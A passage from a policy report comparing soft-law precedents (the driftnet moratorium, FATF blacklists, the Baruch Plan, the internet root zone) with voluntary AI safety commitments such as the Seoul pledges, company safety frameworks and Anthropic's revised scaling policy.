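2. Within 30 days, the President opens talks to end the fishing.
3. If the talks have not succeeded within 90 days, the President orders a ban on fish imports from that country, which has to start within another 45 days.
4. If the country is still fishing after six months, or retaliates, the President can extend the ban to other products.

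Congress also bound the United States itself, giving the wording of a non-binding UN text legal force in the most powerful country involved. Under *16 USC 1826d*, no American official may make a fisheries agreement that would prevent full implementation of the moratorium "as expressed in Resolution 46/215".

Compliance was good but uneven, and the non-binding resolution achieved more in the Pacific than a binding law did in the Mediterranean. Before the ban, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea together had about 800 to 1,000 driftnet boats. Patrols in the North Pacific reported 98 sightings in 2006, some of them of the same boat, and only two in 2011. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2011) gives these figures and also covers the failures in the Mediterranean, where France and Italy gave their driftnets new names and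 legal definitions and kept using them. EU law banned the nets from 2002, and the EU's court ruled against both countries in 2009, but inspectors still found illegal nets in Italian ports in 2011.

Miyaoka's comparison with whaling helps to explain why Japan gave way on driftnets. Japan accepted a moratorium on commercial whaling in the 1980s, largely because of American economic threats. It then used an exception in the whaling convention to keep killing about 300 whales a year for "research", and resisted pressure to stop. Whaling was a smaller industry by then, but it had support in parliament from several parties, and officials feared that a defeat would threaten other kinds of fishing. The driftnet fleet had less support. It employed about 8,000 people and produced 1.6% of the value of Japan's catch, and the big fishing companies didn't much mind losing it. The government also set aside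 money to compensate the fishermen.

American threats were weaker over whaling too. US officials repeatedly certified that Japan was undermining whale conservation, which allowed the President to ban imports of Japanese fish, but no President imposed a ban in the 1980s or 1990s. American fish exporters sold a great deal to Japan and had reason to fear retaliation.

A 1993 law review note, *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing*, credits soft law, public campaigns and American pressure together, and this seems right. The UN resolutions supplied a deadline, a burden of proof and a common body of evidence, and they made the American demand look like an international one. Taiwan respected the text only "in principle" for twenty months, which is a fair indication of what the text could achieve alone.

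### How the Financial Action Task Force makes finance more expensive

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on private companies for most of its pressure on countries. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It is based in Paris and, according to Lawfare, has a staff of 65. Its recommendations describe the laws and checks that every country should have, but no country is legally required to adopt them.

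FATF examines how well countries follow the recommendations and publishes two lists of those that fall short. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the "grey list" as countries that have promised to fix their problems under extra monitoring, and the "blacklist" as high-risk countries that FATF calls on its members to take action against.

The political scientist Julia Morse gives the best-known explanation of why this works. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that banks and investors learn from the lists which countries are risky, and may then restrict those countries' access to capital.

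This could happen without anyone ordering it, as an example with invented figures shows. A London bank earns £300,000 a year by handling payments for a bank in a country FATF has just listed. The London bank must now spend £200,000 a year on extra checks, and its lawyers put the added risk of a fine at £150,000 a year. The client now costs the bank £50,000 a year more than it brings in, so the bank drops it or raises its fees. Importers in the listed country then pay more to send money abroad. Banks there lose business and start lobbying for the laws FATF wants, which is the last step in Morse's account of the process in *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

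Morse sets two conditions. Banks have to regard FATF as a credible judge, and the countries it judges have to be competing for capital.

The evidence for the market part of this explanation is weaker than commonly believed. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, reran the statistical models that had seemed to confirm it and found mixed evidence on whether listing drives investors away. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found that listing often coincided with worse economic and financial figures, especially between 2008 and 2015. In the later period, some figures improved, including stock market values and the share of bad loans. From 2016, FATF added only countries that had committed to reform, so investors may have begun to treat a listing as a sign that things would improve. The study also cautions against treating these correlations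 as effects of listing.

The lists can be useful even if their market effects are weak. A government that changes its laws in time to avoid a listing loses no capital, so there is no financial damage to measure in the cases where the threat worked best. Governments may also respond for other reasons, such as embarrassment or direct pressure from richer countries. After the September 2001 attacks, American diplomats pushed hard for rules on terrorist financing, and the International Monetary Fund and World Bank stepped up their own work on the issue.

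### Who could press the United States?

The United States applied most of the pressure against driftnet fishing, and it gave up little because the main fleets belonged to other countries. An American lobbyist for Japan's fishing industry claimed that the policy served fishermen in Alaska, Washington and Oregon who wanted the salmon for themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991). FATF's pressure comes mainly from banks in rich countries. In both cases, the targets needed access to foreign markets.

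No foreign government has that kind of hold over the United States on AI. Other countries have markets and supplies that American developers need, but withholding them would invite retaliation, and the United States itself backed away from that risk over whaling. The stakes are also much higher, because Japan gave up a small part of its fishing industry to protect its most important alliance, whereas AI is the largest investment project in the American economy.

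Frontier developers are more exposed than the US government because they compete for capital, customers and insurance, so they meet Morse's second condition even though the government does not. If an insurer charged more to cover a developer with poor safety practices, the developer would have a reason to improve them whatever the White House thought of the UN. The obstacle is Morse's first condition. FATF examines each country's laws and how they work in practice, but the Scientific Panel has no right to examine a developer's models or files, so an insurer would learn little from the panel about which developers are riskier.

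Pressure could also come from Americans. Congress wrote resolution 46/215 into law because American environmental groups and fishermen already wanted driftnets banned, and the UN had given them a definition and a date to put in a bill. Some American legislators, AI company employees and campaigners also want limits on frontier AI development, but the four areas of convergence from Geneva contain nothing as specific for them to copy.

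## What happened when one state held the key resource before?

The United States has twice held a resource that other governments wanted to put under international control, and both disputes went to the UN. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs. Until 2016 its government had the final say over changes to the internet's address system. The UN talks on atomic weapons failed, and binding rules came only after several countries had the bomb. The talks on the internet led to a non-binding forum much like the Global Dialogue, and eleven years later the United States gave up its final say over the address system.

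### The offer to give up the bomb

Within a year of bombing Hiroshima, the US government offered to hand over its atomic bombs. This roughly fits Ikenberry's theory of early self-binding, because officials expected the American lead to fade. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, lists the principles behind President Truman's policy, the first of which is that no nation can keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

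Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the detailed plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They first tried to design a system of inspections, but after several weeks they concluded that inspection alone could not work. The steps towards a power station and towards a bomb are largely the same, so an inspector who finds a uranium plant learns little about what its owner intends. One plant of the type then used to separate uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual staff of every rank. Inspectors who did no research of their own might also fail to recognise a new kind of factory.

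Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled the uranium would control the bomb. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. This would make inspection much simpler, because any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

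Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch kept the Authority but made the terms harsher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

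The order of the plan's steps was a serious problem for the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of uranium supplies. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

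Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946) would have banned atomic weapons first and required countries to destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any. Inspection and control would have come later, each country would have punished its own violators, and the veto would have stayed.

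### Ten votes to none

On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten of the twelve members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In a newspaper story filed that day, Kihss (1946) called it "a historic agreement". But the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In February 1947, Gromyko told the UN Security Council why his government objected to the proposals. He called them one-sided and said they came from a wish to secure a monopoly for one country (*Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). He thought that wish was an illusion, since no country could keep such a monopoly indefinitely.

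The Commission wrote two more reports, and in the third, in May 1948, it admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. But the resolution was non-binding, and Wu thinks it was more useful as propaganda than as a step towards cooperation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

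The United States and the Soviet Union could probably never have reached a deal on the bomb. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that many American officials wanted the bomb to defend Europe while their army shrank, and that most thought a Soviet bomb was years away. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked enough good uranium. By the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough.

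Groves's mistake matters because a state wants to bind itself early only if it expects its lead to fade. Truman's stated policy assumed that the American lead would fade, and Bush and Conant predicted almost exactly when the monopoly would end. But many of the people who had to support the policy expected the monopoly to last a long time.

### What the failed talks achieved

The talks had no visible influence on the bomb programmes. Both continued without interruption, and the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

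Criticism in a UN forum led the Soviet government to change its proposal on atomic weapons, but did not affect its bomb programme. In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a ban on atomic weapons without mentioning international control, and American delegates attacked the omission. A Soviet scientific adviser had already written home that the position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved an extra point calling for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies. Cables in the Wilson Center collection show that he attended closely to the wording while his scientists worked on the bomb.

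The Commission's scientific committee also produced a useful report in October 1946. It found no scientific reason to think effective control was impossible, and it identified the points in the production of atomic energy that would need safeguards. The Soviet member objected that the committee's information was "limited and incomplete". His objection was reasonable, because most of the information came from the United States. The Scientific Panel on AI has a similar problem because it relies on what developers choose to publish.

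### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The next serious attempt came after the monopoly had ended. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* traces the International Atomic Energy Agency to President Eisenhower's UN speech of 8 December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs. Eisenhower's proposal led to talks with the Soviet Union, then to wider negotiations on a statute, and the agency began work in 1957.

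The International Atomic Energy Agency was much weaker than the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Its job was to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries did not use its help for weapons, and it did not own the uranium or the plants. Governments had settled for inspection, which Oppenheimer and his colleagues had thought inadequate on its own, and at first inspections covered only some facilities.

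The Soviet Union was sceptical but joined in. According to Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, it saw a chance for influence and scientific collaboration and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide. It also supported India and other developing countries that opposed safeguards. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* describes these countries' fear that inspections would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". Even so, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, whose research appears in the Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the Developing World, and the Creation of the IAEA*, considers the IAEA the first major international organisation that developing countries did much to shape.

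The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, after France and China had also tested bombs. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the other members could share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

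Non-binding UN resolutions helped prepare the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland began pressing the General Assembly for a treaty in 1958, and in 1961 the Assembly unanimously called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1965 it set out principles for the negotiators, including a balance of obligations between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote most of the treaty. The Assembly helped define the terms, but it could not have secured an agreement while the two main nuclear powers were unwilling.

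### Did it take a second bomb?

The dates suggest that binding rules could not be agreed until a second state had the bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues make this argument about the treaty. They think it became possible only when the superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

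The evidence for this is weaker than the dates suggest. The monopoly lasted only four years, at the start of the Cold War, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the hostility. Zaidi and Dafoe think equal nuclear and conventional strength would have made a fair bargain easier to find, but they list this among several distant possibilities, along with Stalin dying in 1945.

The treaty came nineteen years after the Soviet test, so the existence of a second nuclear power was clearly not enough to produce it. The two sides also did not need equal arsenals. In 1968 the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but by then either could do the other unbearable damage. A wide gap in compute between the United States and China would therefore not rule out an agreement, provided that each feared what the other's systems could do.

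The treaty also placed much stricter limits on countries without nuclear weapons than on those with them. If AI follows the same pattern, the first binding rules might come from a bargain between the United States and China to keep dangerous capabilities away from everyone else. Many of the governments that went to Geneva to ask for access would regard that as a defeat.

In the negotiations of 1946, unlike today's, the country with the monopoly proposed binding rules and its rival refused them. The Soviet Union saw the American plan as a way to keep it permanently inferior. China could have the same objection to any limit on AI that fixed each country's share of compute at today's level. A very unequal distribution can therefore discourage the rival, as well as the leader, from accepting limits.

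### Who could edit the internet's master file?

Every internet address ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or Kenya's .ke. The root zone is a short master file that computers use to find the servers for each domain. If someone deleted Kenya's entry, addresses ending in .ke would gradually stop working for most of the world.

Until 2016, a change to this file took several steps:

1. Kenya's registry sent its request to ICANN, a private non-profit organisation in California that worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department.
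2. ICANN checked the request and passed it on.
3. The Commerce Department authorised the change.
4. Verisign, an American company, edited the file and distributed it to the organisations that run the root servers.

In a June 1998 policy statement, the US Commerce Department said it would transfer management of the internet's domain name system to a private organisation, and that it hoped to finish by September 2000. ICANN became that organisation, but the department kept the power to approve changes to the central list of top-level domains.

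Other governments challenged this at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Several, including China, Brazil and Iran, wanted governments to oversee the system together. The United States hardened its position in response, announcing in the summer of 2005 that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone, with no end date. That September the European Union, which Washington had counted on for support, proposed a new arrangement that gave governments a larger role. Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, wrote to her British counterpart to object.

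In Tunis the governments left the American role unchanged. They asked the UN Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society groups could discuss the internet. The Tunis text describes it as "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding" and gives it no oversight function. The Forum first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. Its mandate was temporary at first, like the Dialogue's, but the General Assembly kept renewing it and made it permanent in December 2025.

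In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if ICANN and the internet's users could agree on a replacement. The department's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, and since then changes to the root zone have gone ahead without any government's approval.

### Why Washington let go

**Pressure for legitimacy** is the explanation most favourable to the Forum. The UN summit made a little-known contract a diplomatic grievance, and yearly meetings kept people talking about it. The United States made some concessions. In Tunis it accepted that countries should not interfere in decisions about one another's domains, and in 2009 it gave up its sole right to review ICANN's performance and began sharing the task with international panels. But its first response to the UN dispute was to abandon its plan to give up its oversight role, so the pressure may have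 delayed the handover it is sometimes credited with causing.

The Snowden disclosures fit the timing better. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how widely the United States was spying on internet traffic. In October the heads of ICANN and the other main technical organisations met in Montevideo and called for a faster move to global control of ICANN's functions. These organisations had mostly preferred American oversight to the UN, so their change of position mattered more than another complaint from Beijing. The Commerce Department made its announcement five months later. The spying didn't involve the root zone, but after Snowden fewer people were willing to trust the United States with a special role in the internet.

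American officials preferred a third explanation, that they were completing their 1998 plan. This explains why the role went to a private organisation, but not why the government took sixteen years to announce the transfer.

All of this was probably possible because the United States was giving up little. The approvals were nearly clerical, and the power behind them was hard to use. Everyone would have noticed if the United States had deleted a country's entry, and the root server operators, some of them in Europe and Japan, could have refused to carry the altered file. The United States also kept a good deal, since ICANN is still in California under American law and Verisign, an American company, still edits the file. Even so, members of Congress used spending bills to hold up the transfer, and four states sued at the last moment to stop it.

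These explanations fit together fairly well. The plan identified a body to take over the role, the United States had little to lose by the transfer, and Snowden gave the government a reason to act in 2014. The UN's influence is clearest in the terms of the transfer. The Commerce Department said it would not accept any replacement led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation. Giving the role to a private body was partly a way to stop governments from demanding it at the UN. The Forum's supporters could fairly claim to have helped end American control, but it did not pass to anyone they had chosen.

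### How AI compute compares

These two cases can disprove sweeping claims. The root zone disproves the claim that a state never gives up sole control of an important resource unless a rival acquires it, and the vote of ten to none disproves the claim that nearly unanimous support is enough. But two cases cannot show how often a forum succeeds, especially when both are famous disputes in which many things changed at once. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome of their case, and they advise readers to learn more from the decisions along the way than from the result.

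How far either case applies to AI depends on how similar the resources are.

| | Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Root zone, to 2016 | AI compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | One state | One state | United States 72%, China about 10%, others about 18% |
| Ownership | Government | Private operators, with government approval | Mostly private companies |
| Speed of change | Four years until a rival had it | Little change in 18 years | New capacity doubles every nine months |
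| Visibility to outsiders | Tests detectable, stockpiles secret | Anyone could read the file | Large sites visible, their work hidden |
| Cost to the holder of sharing control | Very high | Low | High |

In the number of countries that hold it, AI already looks more like nuclear weapons in the 1950s than in 1946, since China has its own chips and its models are not far behind. Once two nuclear rivals can each be sure of striking back after an attack, more bombs add little, so both lose little by agreeing to limits. But Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. The United States and China might therefore never reach the stage at which both would rather stop.

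Private ownership makes AI harder to bargain over than either precedent. Truman could offer to give up the bombs because his government owned them, and the Commerce Department could give up oversight of the root zone by letting a contract expire. An American president could not promise limits on training in the same way, because private companies own the computers.

The speed of change in AI is a problem for any forum that meets once a year. The UN Atomic Energy Commission negotiated for almost three and a half years. At the present rate, the flow of new AI computing capacity would grow more than twentyfold in that time, so rules written at the start could be out of date by the end.

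The nuclear comparison holds only partly for **visibility**. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that nuclear energy depends on specific materials found in only some places and that bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be neither expensive nor hard to hide. This is a good objection to treating AI software like a bomb, but it applies less well to frontier training, which still needs huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much power as a city. These chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium. But an outsider who finds such a building cannot tell whether it is training a dangerous model or choosing advertisements. The consultants of 1946 had much the same difficulty with inspecting uranium plants.

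AI differs most from the root zone in how much the United States would lose by sharing control. In the root zone, it gave up an approval that it could hardly ever have refused. Compute earns money every day, and the government can restrict it by degrees, as it has done with chip licences and did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Even the atomic bomb was less flexible, since Wu judges it was too powerful for the United States to use in the political struggles of the late 1940s.

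The root zone is therefore a better guide to minor concessions, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents, than to limits on training.

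## Have voluntary AI commitments changed what developers do?

Voluntary commitments have changed what AI developers publish, and probably how some of them test their models. But no international pledge is known to have stopped, delayed or shrunk a frontier training run.

Governments have asked companies for three main sets of promises. The White House began collecting the first set from leading AI companies in July 2023. The G7 published the second, a code of conduct for developers, that October under its Hiroshima AI Process. Britain and South Korea announced the third, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

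None of these texts came from a universal forum. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics did, but it is addressed to governments and offers companies only "ethical guidance", as Golpayegani and colleagues point out. The Dialogue's common understandings will also be agreements among governments. The companies' own promises are therefore an easier test of soft law than the Dialogue will be.

### What companies promised in Seoul

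Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and developers from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Four more joined later. The UK government was still adding names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, days before the companies' main deadline.

By that deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework, which is a policy for finding and handling severe risks from its models. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The companies' core promises were to:

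1. assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it
3. explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds
4. "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not do so

Suppose a company decides that its models must not help a biology student make a dangerous virus. It tests a new model and finds that the model gives real help. It then adds filters that block such answers and tests again. If people can still get around the filters, the company has promised not to release the model.

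The company makes every judgement in this process. It picks the threshold, designs the tests and decides whether the filters are good enough, and nobody was responsible for checking its work. The signatories agreed to seek input from their home governments on thresholds "as appropriate", and to publish what they do unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### Who published a framework

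According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had published a framework by September 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a small American developer. By March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve. The new ones came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, although xAI's was a draft, which it finalised in August.

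A year later, the number of signatories with a suitable published policy was still twelve, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts those two as failures as well, and finds that eight of the twenty signatories broke their promise, including all three Chinese ones. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which make some of the best-known Chinese models, never signed.

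The timing of companies' frameworks is the best evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. Eight companies published frameworks in the roughly six months around the commitments' deadline, and none did in the following year. If companies had been publishing on their own schedules, the dates would be more spread out.

The Seoul summit's commitments mostly affected companies that were following the leaders. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released detailed policies before the summit. By Epoch AI's median estimates, those three used about three-quarters of the compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. The other two, Meta and xAI, are the ones the summit may have persuaded to write a framework.

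### What the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored all twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, while Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere 8%.

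Aviation has had decades to develop its standards, so low marks against them are not surprising. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that many companies could promise much more than they do. The individual rankings are less reliable. The reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of third-ranked G42, and another rating project gives Meta 5%, compared with the reviewers' 21%.

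The frameworks are weak on some of the points where the Seoul text was most specific. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. The signatories also promised to hold back a dangerous model, but the frameworks usually leave that decision to executives. The median score on measures against loss of control was 6%. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

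The signatories had also promised to explain any changes to their approach. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification:

- Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates". It also allows the company to justify a release by how little risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose.
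- xAI had committed to having outside experts try to break its safeguards. In the final version it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications.

xAI also released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had promised to share such results. Grok 4's scores on cyber tests were above the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework came out a month later without those thresholds.

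Outsiders could see these changes because the companies had published the earlier versions. That is a benefit of the Seoul process, but nobody could make xAI restore the thresholds.

### The White House scores

The White House commitments covered more topics than the Seoul ones. Fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. Their eight promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and labelling AI-generated images and sound.

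Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. For the promise on model weights, for example, they asked whether the company described its cybersecurity for the weights, had a programme against insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

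The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores they describe are consistent with 17%. Some companies may have good security and say little about it, since publishing the details could help a thief. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points.

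Some of the high scores are not very impressive. The companies averaged 92% on labelling images and sound, partly because the researchers gave full marks to companies that make no image or audio models. All sixteen described what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The study cannot show how much the commitments changed developers' behavior, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be the usual selection problem with soft law.

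The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it and whether they would have taken those steps anyway.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima process includes a reporting system in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Nobody audits the answers, and a developer that stays out faces no penalty.

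The May 2026 update added more data sources to the reporting framework, according to Tanner and colleagues. Officials are also encouraging companies to classify AI incidents with an existing OECD scheme. A shared scheme would be useful coordination, but it concerns how companies describe their conduct and does not limit what they do.

### From pledge to law

Parts of the voluntary commitments are now law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally.

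| | Anthropic's 2023 policy | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Published | To be published by February 2025 | Goes to the AI Office | Must be published |
| Risk thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developer describes its own |
| Promise to stop if risks are too high | Yes, except in an extreme emergency | Yes, "in the extreme" | Yes | No |
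| Penalty | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

Penalties make a difference. xAI broke its promise on Grok 4 without legal consequences, but California can now fine a large developer that violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A million-dollar fine is also very little to a company that spends billions on compute, and it gives companies some reason to promise less in their frameworks.

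South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a looser connection to the commitments. It requires developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. The Seoul signatories had promised risk assessment "across the AI lifecycle", and South Korea co-hosted the summit. But the phrase is common in risk management, and South Korea's parliament had been considering AI bills for years. The law does not require developers to publish a framework with thresholds.

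The basic idea came from company practice. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and it already included the written policy, the thresholds and the promise to stop. METR did much to popularise such frameworks. Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar claim, though it has an interest in taking credit. It also claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months". This is right for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months.

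The Seoul commitments probably made it easier to require safety frameworks by law. In mid-2024, such a law would have imposed a practice of three or four companies on everyone else. By the time California passed SB 53 in September 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, and nearly all American frontier developers had promised two governments that they would write one. Legislators could present the requirement as something the industry had already accepted. Proving that the commitments had this effect would take evidence from the people who drafted the laws, because similar wording alone doesn't show which text they worked from.

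According to Tanner and colleagues, SB 53's incident-reporting rules also draw on a study that California commissioned and on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by about thirty governments after the 2023 summit at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, led that review. International evidence has therefore already informed a law in the state where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, without the US government's help. The Scientific Panel could have a similar effect without first needing an agreement in New York.

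California's SB 53 requires developers to write down how they handle severe risks, but it leaves out their voluntary promise to hold back a model that fails their own tests.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had made that promise more clearly than any other developer. It described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops this commitment.

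Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, among its own commitments. It moved some future safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to its recommendations for the industry.

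Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

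Anthropic also said that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The political climate was another reason, since the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

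Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals. It describes the goals as public targets, not "hard commitments".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that safety promises from AI companies are worth nothing. Anthropic had already dropped a 2023 promise to define its next level of safeguards before its models reached the current one, without flagging the change in its main version history, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Since February the company has revised the policy four more times, to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

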